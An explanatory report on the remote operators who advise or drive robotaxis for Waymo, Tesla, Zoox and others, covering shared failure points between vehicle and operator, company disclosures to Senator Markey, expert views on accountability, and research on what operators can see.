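# Remote robotaxi operators and the faults they share with the vehicle

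## How a remote operator sees and reaches a driverless taxi

A robotaxi drives itself in ordinary traffic with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet, and Tesla, Zoox and several smaller firms run or test their own. All of these companies employ remote operators, who work in distant offices and advise a vehicle, or in some cases drive it, when it needs help deciding how to proceed or gets stuck. A remote operator usually sees the street only through the vehicle's own cameras and can reach the vehicle only over its mobile data link. A single fault can therefore disable the vehicle and cut off the operator's help at the same time.

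Few people outside the industry knew much about this work before 2026. In February of that year Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about it to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office analysed the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and published the companies' letters in a single file. The first letter, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), is from a company that runs driverless trucks. The letters are the fullest public description of remote operation in the United States, but each company described its own operations and left out what it considered confidential.

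### One question from a street in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

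The question and the answer each crossed a long chain of equipment. Lu, Zhong and Shi, in *Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the general path, and the companies' own accounts fill in some of the detail:

1. Cameras on the vehicle capture the scene. So do its other sensors, typically radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drives the vehicle, interprets the sensor data and reaches a point that it cannot settle with enough confidence. It sends a confirmation request, a question for a remote assistant to answer before the vehicle proceeds.
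3. Onboard software encodes and compresses the video to save bandwidth. High-resolution video still needs at least 4 to 10 megabits per second, which a cellular network cannot always supply to a moving vehicle.
4. A modem sends the data over the cellular network to the company's servers. At Waymo, the servers match the request with a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of question.
5. The agent's workstation decodes the stream and displays it. An agent at Waymo gets live pictures from the exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car perceives around it, and can rewind the recording, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024).
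6. The agent chooses an answer, which goes back through the workstation, servers, network and modem. The ADS then accepts or rejects it and moves the vehicle.

Waymo wrote in its letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", most of which the agent spends looking and responding. The ADS keeps processing the scene in the meantime, and Waymo told the senator that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before a human answers.

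The vehicle needs some of this equipment for its own driving. The rest serves only the remote operator.

| Component | Does the vehicle need it to drive? | Does the remote operator need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Yes | Yes |
| Lidar and radar | Yes, where fitted | Indirectly, through the 3D drawing |
| Onboard power and computers | Yes | Yes |
| The ADS's interpretation of the scene | Yes | In part: it triggers the request, words the question and supplies the 3D drawing |
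| Video compression | No | Yes |
| Modem and cellular network | Not for steering and braking | Yes |
| Company servers | Not for steering and braking | Yes |
| Workstation, office power and office network | No | Yes |

A fault in any of the first four rows can affect the vehicle and the operator at the same time. A fault in a lower row leaves the vehicle able to steer and brake, but may still end the trip. Motional and Nuro told the senator that their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state when they lose the connection. Waymo described a similar design in which the car keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over. In this report, "the link" means the whole data path from the modem to the operator's workstation.

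The fourth row is easy to overlook because it lists no hardware whose absence an operator would notice. Waymo's agents do not watch vehicles continuously, and Tesla's can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a case, after the vehicle or a rider has asked for help. If the ADS makes an error with high confidence, it sends no request and nobody looks. Zoox said its staff monitor the fleet but take part in a decision only after a request.

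### Backups that fail together

A common-cause failure is a single fault or event that disables two or more safeguards meant to back each other up. Suppose someone sets two alarm clocks, both plugged into the wall. The second clock helps if the first one breaks, but a power cut overnight stops both. An independent backup, such as a battery-powered clock, still works despite the fault that disabled the first safeguard.

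The battery clock keeps working in a power cut, but the battery doesn't help if the traveller misread the ticket and set both clocks an hour late. So it makes little sense to ask whether a backup is independent without naming the fault.

A remote operator sees the road through the vehicle's own cameras. When the picture is clear but the ADS commits a misclassification, meaning that it detects something but assigns it the wrong kind or meaning, the operator has a good chance of reading the picture correctly, provided that the ADS has sent a request for help. Lu and colleagues list leaves, mud and even a dragonfly among the things that can suddenly block a camera, and they count such cases as a reason to have remote operators. But the operator receives the picture from that same blocked camera. Other cameras on the vehicle may still cover part of the scene, and the operator may recognise at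 once that the lens is dirty, but they can help much less than someone standing on the pavement could.

### Advice and driving

The usual definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers call J3016. They rest on one underlying concept, the dynamic driving task. It comprises everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, recognising objects and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination. Four further terms build on it:

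- An **automated driving system** is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis.
- **Remote assistance** is information or advice that a distant person gives to a driverless vehicle, in response to some event, so that the trip can continue when the ADS "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS does all of the driving throughout.
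- **Remote driving** is the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task by a distant person, who has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed.
- A **minimal risk condition** is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Pulling onto the shoulder can achieve it, and so can stopping in the lane of travel.

In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Remote assistance is useful here because a person can recognize at a glance what the software could not, but that person relies entirely on the vehicle's cameras.

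Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a trade magazine, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance using the example of a vehicle that cannot find a way past an obstacle. In remote driving, a person in the operations centre steers and brakes the vehicle past the obstacle with a joystick linked by radio. In remote assistance, the person sends instructions and the vehicle performs the pass itself. The distinction also affects how engineers classify the vehicle. A Level 4 vehicle, the class to which Waymo assigns its cars, must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without any human help.

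Waymo's practice goes beyond the SAE definition in one respect. According to its letter, the ADS requests help in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". Some confirmation requests therefore come from vehicles that could have continued without help, and others from vehicles that are stuck. A count of requests would mix the two, so it would not by itself show how much the fleet depends on its remote staff.

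### What each company lets its operators do

Most contact between Waymo's cars and its remote agents consists of questions and answers. In one example from Waymo, the automated driving system (ADS) encounters an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site and sends an agent a question about which lane they are meant to close. In harder cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. In another Waymo example, an agent guides a car partly into a private driveway, which the ADS normally avoids, to let a truck through a narrow blocked street. The ADS checks each proposal against its sensor data and may delay or refuse it. Other requests are unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a cabin is clean.

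A separate Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. NTSB investigators recorded that after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian on 24th Street in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

Waymo also has a tool that comes closer to remote driving. If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in a lane beside the shoulder, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used the function outside training. Whether it counts as remote driving depends on who watches for obstacles while the car moves, which Waymo did not explain. There are currently few roads where the tool can be used, because California banned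 Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after its cars had entered work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

Motional's letter describes a narrower role. The vehicle stops and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a crowded pick-up area. May Mobility's agents likewise suggest or approve driving choices and have no access to the controls. Zoox's agents can assess a scene or suggest a path. Their tool gives them pictures and sound from the vehicle and shows the ADS's planned action. Nuro described only "limited, structured input". All four companies, like Aurora, told the senator that their staff cannot drive a vehicle remotely. Guidance from an industry consortium, AVSC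 (2023), makes the same distinction between advising a vehicle and driving it, and Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD in 2025 to audit its programme against that guidance.

Tesla lets its operators do more. They can advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short distance forward or back, lock and unlock its doors, and reboot its systems. According to Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026, they may take direct control only after all of these have failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less, and the software must first check the quality of the connection and the health of the vehicle. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it on foot.

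Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* found three collisions under remote control in Tesla's filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In July 2025 an operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases a safety monitor had asked for help. In May 2026, in Houston, an operator was reversing the car on a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in these filings ended in a collision, which is to be expected because an intervention that goes well doesn't produce a crash report. The three cases do show that a low speed limit makes a remote driver's mistakes less severe but doesn't prevent them.

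### Where the operators sit, and how many there are

The companies gave these details in their letters of February and March 2026:

| Company | Where remote operators work | People on duty | Length of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | About 70 | About 9 hours |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | No figure | 7.5 hours of active work |
| Zoox | Several US centres | No figure | No figure |
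| Motional | Las Vegas | No figure | No figure |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | "A relatively small number" employed | 7 hours 45 minutes |
| Nuro | United States | No figure | No figure |
| Aurora (trucks) | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | No figure | 12 hours |

Waymo keeps its ratio of operators to vehicles confidential, but its published figures allow a rough estimate. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, as of 17 February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The true load is probably lighter because some vehicles are always charging or parked, though the 70 agents also include the Event Response Team.

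Measuring rides and miles per agent, instead of vehicles per agent, avoids counting parked cars. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides and 4 million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is one hour for about every 34 rides and 340 miles. A human taxi driver covers perhaps 15 or 20 miles in an hour of city traffic, so these agents could be following only a small part of the driving closely.

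The February figures may be out of date. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With the same 70 agents, that would mean 57 to 64 vehicles each, but Waymo may have hired more people since. For Tesla, Electrek cited tracker data showing roughly 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, but without a staffing figure we can't calculate the number of cars per agent.

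About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines; none of the other six companies uses operators abroad. These agents hold Philippine driving licences, and their connection is slower, with a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds compared with 150 for the American centres. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects to both the delay and the foreign licences, which it argues cannot replace passing an American test. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local road rules and keeps the most complex work in the United States. The Austin school bus incident is weak evidence for the senator's position, because the agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

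Waymo and Zoox each spread their staff over more than one centre so that work can continue if one goes down. Waymo's systems pass the work to another centre automatically, and Zoox gives a fire drill as an example of when a backup is needed. Having more centres doesn't help when a car's own modem has failed.

### The number nobody would give

Senator Markey asked each company how often its vehicles call on remote operators, per mile or per trip, and in what share of cases the human input changes the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said only that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility argued that publishing its rate could mislead because the rate keeps changing and companies measure it differently. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets at the end of its letter.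 Motional came closest to answering by disclosing that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now, but it gave no total, so the number of interactions may have risen or fallen.

Waymo's main objection has some merit. The raw count of requests exaggerates how much the cars depend on people if the ADS resolves most of them before anyone replies. But the senator also asked how often human input had changed the plan, which would have addressed that problem, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

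The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the refusals mainly as a sign that the vehicles may be less autonomous than their makers claim. The refusals also prevent anyone outside Waymo from working out what share of its agents' answers are wrong, because the number of answers is secret. Similarly, Tesla's three crashes could have come from thirty remote drives or thirty thousand. When it released its findings, the office announced that the senator would soon introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for operators' location, their qualifications and the delay on the link.

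## Three views of what the remote operator adds to safety

Because the companies keep those figures secret, people base their arguments about remote operators mostly on how the vehicles should behave. Waymo, Zoox and most of their competitors describe the operator as an adviser the vehicle can do without. Tesla also lets its operators drive as a last resort, and counts that as redundancy. The engineer Philip Koopman, the former Navy pilot Missy Cummings and Senator Markey believe, for somewhat different reasons, that operators make decisions that can hurt or protect people, and that governments should set safety standards for the work.

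### The operator as an adviser

The companies claim that the ADS will reject bad advice from the operator and will bring the vehicle to a safe stop if no advice arrives. Neither claim assumes that the operator is competent. If both are true, a mistake or an absence in the operations centre can only cause a delay.

Zoox makes this argument most fully in its letter to the senator. It wrote that its ADS can operate without a connection to remote staff and can pull over by itself, so the staff never have to respond quickly to prevent a collision. For the same reason, it considers delay on the link less critical than it would be for remote driving. Zoox also said that even if the operator is looking at an outdated image, the vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

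Interiano wrote that Aurora's design requires the truck to remain safe if a remote specialist fails to respond, for whatever reason. The truck would then carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional said it does not use remote assistance as a failsafe. Its vehicles have usually stopped or slowed right down by the time they request help. If the agent cannot solve the problem, they stay put, and Motional may send someone to them.

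Waymo says its agents have no part in avoiding collisions. The ADS handles evasive steering and braking, and after detecting a crash it pulls over whether or not an agent has confirmed the crash. Waymo checks with every software release that the ADS still rejects unsafe paths. In one of its examples, a car delayed following an agent's suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified to a Senate committee in February 2026 that the vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task and that the remote staff only give it an input, as Yoshida reported in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*.

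One view is that the benefit of remote assistance is mainly commercial. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* explains the industry guidance this way, saying that a remote assistant saves the fleet the cost and delay of sending somebody out to a stuck vehicle. Not letting operators drive the vehicle also has a security benefit. Interiano pointed out that because Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, an intruder cannot drive them either.

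The argument is most convincing for physical hazards. Whatever an agent has said, the car's own sensors can detect a cyclist as the car starts to move. Questions about what a signal means are harder, because a red light or a school bus's stop arm puts nothing solid in the car's path, and the Austin car accepted a wrong answer to such a question.

Waymo also says in its letter that asking for help when the ADS could proceed anyway is "a helpful safety redundancy". This fits awkwardly with the rest of the letter, because if the requests make the cars safer, losing the agents must make them a little less safe. The two positions are compatible if the ADS is safe enough alone and the agents add a safety margin, but Waymo gave the senator no estimate of that margin.

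### The operator as a last-resort driver

Tesla accepts most of this. It told the senator that its automated driving system can handle common and uncommon situations without remote help, but in its letter it also describes remote driving as a "redundancy measure" for rare cases.

Tesla's case for remote driving starts with a car that has already stopped in what the company calls a compromising position. If the car is standing across a traffic lane and the ADS cannot find a way out that it will accept, more advice will not help. Without remote driving, the car remains an obstacle until a first responder or a Tesla employee arrives. A remote operator may remove the danger in under a minute by moving the car a few metres at walking pace. So Tesla can agree with Zoox that the vehicle stops itself and still see a need for remote driving when it stops in a dangerous place.

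Tesla's software checks the connection and the car before allowing remote driving, so it is available only when both are in reasonable order. A remote operator can therefore help when the ADS cannot plan its way out of a construction site, but not when the modem is dead. A car with a failed camera might not pass the health check either. Tesla's second centre, in Palo Alto, backs up the staff in Austin but doesn't help with faults on the vehicle.

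Waymo rejects remote driving, arguing that it is far more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. But it built the 2 mph tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, and calls it an additional safeguard. The two companies seem to agree that a car stopped in a fast lane may need a person to get it out, but seem to differ over how much control that person should have.

Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, gives remote driving qualified support. When a computer cannot handle a situation, he would rather it hand the whole task to a qualified human driver than take advice and carry on, because a full handover makes clear who is in charge. He expects that remote drivers will often be infeasible, though, and in those cases he wants a driver in the vehicle. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, suggests that remote driving might work in small, carefully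 chosen areas with dedicated high-speed connections, and that low speeds would help. Tesla has adopted the low speeds, but it uses remote driving on public streets, where its operators have had three collisions.

### The operator as someone whose decisions can do harm

The companies distinguish driving from advising by asking who controls the vehicle's motion. Koopman rejects this test in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, arguing that the key issue is "whether the remote operator's decision can cause harm to road users", regardless of whether the operator has a steering wheel. He lists decisions that a remote assistant might make: what a police officer's hand signal means, whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, when to cross into the opposite lane to get around an obstruction, and whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.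 The industry's definition would class all of these as advice, although a wrong decision in any of them could kill someone.

Koopman supports the test with a thought experiment. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her while it was pulling over. He asks what we would think if the car had instead waited for its remote staff, and an operator had approved the move and then ignored signs that someone was trapped underneath. Few people would call that operator blameless. Koopman also cites a real case from January 2024, when a Waymo car entered an intersection on a red light after a remote operator's mistaken command, and a moped rider with a green light fell. Nobody reported an injury.

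Peña had told the Senate that the remote assistant's contribution was just one additional input. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that an accelerator pedal is also just one input among many to a modern car's computer, and the person pressing it is still a driver. The comparison is only partly fair, because a driver presses the pedal continuously and the computer nearly always acts on it, while Waymo's agents answer occasional questions. But it does show that providing only one input doesn't by itself rule out being a driver.

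Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, proposes replacing the choice between driver and assistant with six roles. A person can fill any of them on site or remotely. His definitions divide what the companies call remote assistance into several different jobs:

| Role | What the person does | A remote example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | A Tesla employee driving a badly placed car |
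| Supervisor | Watches all the time and steps in without waiting for a request | Someone watching live video with an emergency stop button |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan when the system asks | A Waymo agent answering a confirmation request |
| Responder | Deals with an open-ended problem after something has gone wrong | Waymo's Event Response Team after a collision |
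| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take another role | An agent waiting for the next request |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses and repairs faults, and checks that the vehicle is fit for use | A Tesla employee rebooting a car's systems |

A supervisor is responsible for noticing the problem, while a decider relies on the system to detect it. A decider becomes a responder when the question changes from "is this light red?" to one such as "what should I do now?" By that measure, a Waymo agent who plans a route out of a blocked street is a responder, although Waymo uses the same job title for deciders and responders.

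The dispute is over the decider role. Koopman argues that a system requests an answer only when it is not sure enough to act. The answer must therefore be able to change what the vehicle does, since otherwise there would be no reason to request it, and a person with that influence over a vehicle in traffic has a duty to take care over the answer.

Waymo's cars can send questions to remote agents even when the ADS could proceed. When an answer takes several seconds, requesting it early is a sensible precaution, even if most answers turn out not to matter. Koopman anticipates this defence and responds that the test is whether a different answer would have changed the car's behaviour. That seems right, but it narrows his claim, because agents still have a real effect on safety in the cases that pass the test. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such cases there are.

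Koopman also worries that nobody will answer for a crash that bad advice causes. The companies hold the ADS responsible for safety, but a computer is not a legal person. State laws are inconsistent. Susanna Gallun, an attorney at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida that Texas law names the ADS as the operator, which pushes an injured person towards a product-liability claim, while Alabama treats someone who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its driver. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible because its computer accepted the advice. He also wants states to require licences, training records, logs of who handled each request, and operators within reach of local law. He first argued strongly against blaming individual assistants. In his 2026 slides, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, he accepts that assistants and their employers should both be accountable,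 but only so far as they could have avoided the harm.

Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, reached a similar position by studying drone crews. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarises her lessons from the military's early mistakes. Delay made drones hard to control. Confusing controls caused crashes, and one crew shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. Crews watching many drones became overwhelmed in a crisis and bored the rest of the time. The military rewrote its training once it understood which skills the job needed, and gave drones a plan for lost contact, such as flying to a safe area or landing. Cummings thinks robotaxi companies are repeating several of these errors.

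Cummings told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that remote operators are "babysitting" every self-driving car today. That overstates what Waymo's agents do, since they do not watch cars between requests. In one of her simulator studies, people drove for four hours, and their brain activity dropped on average after about 20 minutes. Such a drop is a serious problem for a supervisor, but probably a smaller one for an agent who answers a series of short questions.

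Senator Markey puts more weight on who the operators are and where they work. In a letter to Waymo on 3 February, Markey (2026) called them "a critical backup" for moments when the vehicle cannot work out the right decision. His office later argued that a vehicle designed to stop when it loses contact with its operator must rely on that operator. This doesn't show that the vehicle relies on the operator for safety, because it may need one only to continue its trip. His office's better point is that the companies assume the vehicle can get off the road without guidance.

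All three critics dislike the use of overseas operators, though their reasons differ in part. Cummings mentions delay. Koopman asks whether the police could give the operator a sobriety test after a crash. Markey objects to the delay and the foreign licences, and fears that a hostile group could seize an overseas centre.

Two legal scholars worry more about losing the operator altogether. After a power cut in December 2025 left Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco intersections, Matthew Wansley of the Cardozo School of Law told Axios that remote help may matter more to safety than outsiders know (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith guessed that the help could have failed because the wireless network went down, the cars rejected everything the agents suggested, or the company managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo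 later blamed a backlog of requests.

Smith's second guess deserves attention, even though Waymo gives a different explanation. The companies present the car's power to reject advice as a protection, but a car that rejects good advice could stay stuck in traffic even with a competent operator on the line. Smith and Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by the vehicles.

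### Where the views agree

Waymo and Koopman agree that nobody should count on a remote operator to prevent an imminent collision. Waymo says its vehicles' requests for help do not serve that purpose, and Koopman thinks a remote person can help reliably only after the vehicle has reached a stable state on its own. The senator's office does not go that far, but argues that if a vehicle needs guidance to escape a life-threatening situation, the delay on the link could determine whether anyone is hurt. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman counts a vehicle's failure to ask for help among the pressing safety questions. That failure would prevent both Tesla's remote drivers and Waymo's advisers from helping.

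The critics do not want to get rid of remote operators either. Markey (2026) wrote to the federal road safety regulator on 31 March that such operators are not inherently unsafe and may be an important form of redundancy. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman says he does not imagine people overseas steering cars through American streets.

Koopman's slides also state that safety must hold even in a complete communications blackout. Zoox and Aurora would agree, and they say their vehicles already meet that standard, so much of the disagreement is factual. But who should be held responsible for bad advice is a legal choice that no measurement of the vehicles will settle.

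### Five questions of fact

Koopman's slides set out what has to happen for remote help to work. The system must recognise a situation its training did not cover and reduce the risk. It must then reach a skilled person who is available, and that person must understand the scene and have the authority to act. The views differ on five questions, drawn from these steps and the companies' two claims about bad advice and safe stops.

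1. What can the operator see? Tesla's remote driver has to find obstacles, so Tesla needs a good answer here, while Zoox's safety claim needs very little from the operator. Koopman told Axios' *Future of Mobility* that people are good at muddling through unfamiliar situations, where machine learning does worst. But he also points out that a remote person cannot feel bumps or tell where a sound comes from, and may get poor video at night. He guesses that such a person could need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene.

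2. Does the vehicle catch wrong advice? The companies say that it does. The critics cite the Austin school bus. If the ADS catches only advice that would lead to a collision, its protection does not extend to traffic rules and signals.

3. How much does delay matter? Zoox says it matters little, because the ADS checks advice against the scene in front of it. Markey argues that an old picture can make even advice unsafe, and Koopman says the answer depends on what the company uses its operators for. One incident shows how hard it is to separate delay from bad judgement. Koopman attributes the red-light case to an incorrect command. Cummings, describing what appears to be the same event, says the light still looked yellow in the operator's video when it had already turned red.

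4. Can the vehicle stop safely alone? Aurora, Waymo and Zoox say yes. Tesla's case for remote driving assumes that some stops leave the car in a bad place. Smith has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition, and he doubts that a system deserves its Level 4 label if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

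5. Do many vehicles need help at once? The companies' argument deals with one vehicle and one operator. Koopman points out that the more readily vehicles ask for help, the more staff a company needs in a citywide emergency, when dozens or hundreds of waiting cars could block ambulances. He told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Zoox says it will reduce the number of vehicles in service if its staff become too busy. Cummings wants a backup for the remote operation itself, and both she and Koopman would require extra permits for large fleets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

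Delays and queues matter more if vehicles cannot always stop safely on their own. If every vehicle can reach a harmless place by itself, a slow link or a long wait for an agent only makes passengers late. If some vehicles stop in live lanes, a longer wait exposes people to traffic for longer, and a network failure that strands one car is likely to strand others nearby.

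## Does the operator see anything the vehicle misses?

A remote operator can't see an object that none of the vehicle's sensors captured, but may interpret what they did capture better than the ADS does. The operator is therefore a good backup when the ADS misinterprets sensor data, but almost no help when the sensors miss an object.

| Fault | Examples | Can a remote operator correct it? |
|---|---|---|
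| **Missing information:** the sensors did not capture the object | Mud on a lens, a child behind a parked SUV, a person under the car | Rarely, because the screen lacks the object too |
| **Misclassification:** the sensors captured the object or event, but the ADS gives it the wrong kind or meaning | An empty bag treated as a solid obstacle, a frontal collision recorded as a side impact | Often, if the picture is clear and the ADS asks |
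| **Unnoticed error:** the ADS is wrong but has no doubts, so it sends no request | Wet concrete taken for ordinary road | No, because nobody is looking |

The last row overlaps with the other two because an unnoticed error begins as missing information or a misclassification. The ADS then continues because it has not detected a problem.

An operator can sometimes infer what the vehicle's sensors don't show. Waymo's agents can rewind the recording, so an agent might see somebody walk towards the front of the car and never come out on the other side. Operators can also use the surroundings. A person who sees parents' cars lined up outside a school would expect children to step out from behind them, even with no child in view. But these inferences take time and can be wrong.

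Errors the vehicle does not notice are more troubling, because the operator might have corrected them easily. Koopman suggests that many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle did not detect that it needed help. His example is freshly poured concrete, which cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into. The cars did not stay away because the construction markings around it were not similar enough to their training data. Most adults would recognise that scene even on a poor video feed.

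A sharper screen or a faster link doesn't help an operator catch an error if the vehicle never requests help. A company could pay people to watch every vehicle all the time, but that would bring back much of the labour that robotaxis are meant to save. It could also make the ADS request help more readily. Koopman warns that measuring how often vehicles request help can work against safety if it pressures a company to reduce the number. Waymo told Senator Markey that its requests per mile have fallen, but that doesn't show whether the ADS now interprets more scenes correctly or has become more confident without being right more often.

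### What the screen leaves out

When the ADS does request help, the operator still starts at a disadvantage. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies a well-known psychological model of situation awareness, which has three levels. The operator has to perceive the relevant parts of the scene, such as signs, the road layout and other road users, then understand what they mean for the vehicle, and finally predict what will happen next. Each level depends on the one below, so an operator who hasn't perceived a pedestrian can't predict where that pedestrian will go. The same work cites a 2001 experiment in which remote observers who relied on video did badly at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

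Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) point out in *Revisiting Direct Control* that ordinary video has no depth, so remote drivers struggle to judge how far away an obstacle is. Cameras also perform worse in darkness and sun glare. Each camera covers only part of the surroundings, and the picture can distort at the edges or fail to match where software joins two views. Compression then removes more detail before the video leaves the vehicle. The ADS works from the sensor data on board, so on a poor connection the operator may have a worse view than the ADS.

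Koopman points out that remote drivers lose the direction of sounds and the feel of bumps. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) recommends that tests of remote drivers include questions about the slope of the road and the vehicle's speed, because people normally sense both through the body.

These losses matter more for some jobs than for others. An agent checking whether a traffic light is red needs a clear view of the light but little sense of depth or movement, while a Tesla operator steering past a barricade needs to know where each corner of the car is.

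Extra camera views don't always help the operator. Mutzenich (2022) found that people had worse awareness of a remote scene when the display included a rear-view feed. She also found that people watching 360-degree video made faster and more accurate choices with a headset than with a screen. In an earlier study, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), ten people watched eight videos of motorways, main roads, country roads and residential streets. When each video stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers used the answers to catalogue what remote viewers notice, but they had no comparison group at the roadside, so they couldn't measure how much the viewers missed.

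Kuczma and colleagues tested whether a better display can make up for some of the losses, and they used a real car-sized vehicle where many earlier studies had used simulators or small robots. Eighteen people, mostly students with little or no experience of remote driving, took it round an obstacle course about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. They had to park, make a tight turn, avoid obstacles and halt at a stop line. Each person drove the course three times with different displays:

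- front and side cameras
- lidar points, seen from above and behind the vehicle
- the front camera together with a lidar view from directly above.

The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour one. Participants finished faster with the combined display than with either of the others, and gave it 77.9 out of 100 for usability. They also found it less demanding, rating their mental workload at about 35 out of 100.

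The result is encouraging but not strong. Two of the main differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.046, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so a repeat with 18 other people could easily fail to reproduce them. Conditions were also much easier than on a city street. The operators sat in the same car park as the vehicle, the weather was steady, the obstacles stayed still, and the video transmitter added no more than 25 milliseconds of delay.

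The experiment suggests that some of the lost information is recoverable. The vehicle's lidar had measured the distances, but the camera display didn't show them. However, the combined display could not show anything the vehicle had failed to sense. It also left out some of the lidar data because the software, to avoid clutter, removed points it classified as ground using a height threshold of 20 centimetres. A kerb or a low tree stump could therefore disappear from the display.

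### Three crashes under remote driving

Tesla's three reported crashes under remote driving all involved fixed objects (a fence, a construction barricade and a tree stump), so the operators did not have to predict anyone else's movements.

Only the Houston account suggests that the operator could not see the obstacle. Tesla describes the stump as "hidden" in the narrative Electrek quotes. Someone walking around the car might have found it, although a driver in the seat could also have missed it in the grass.

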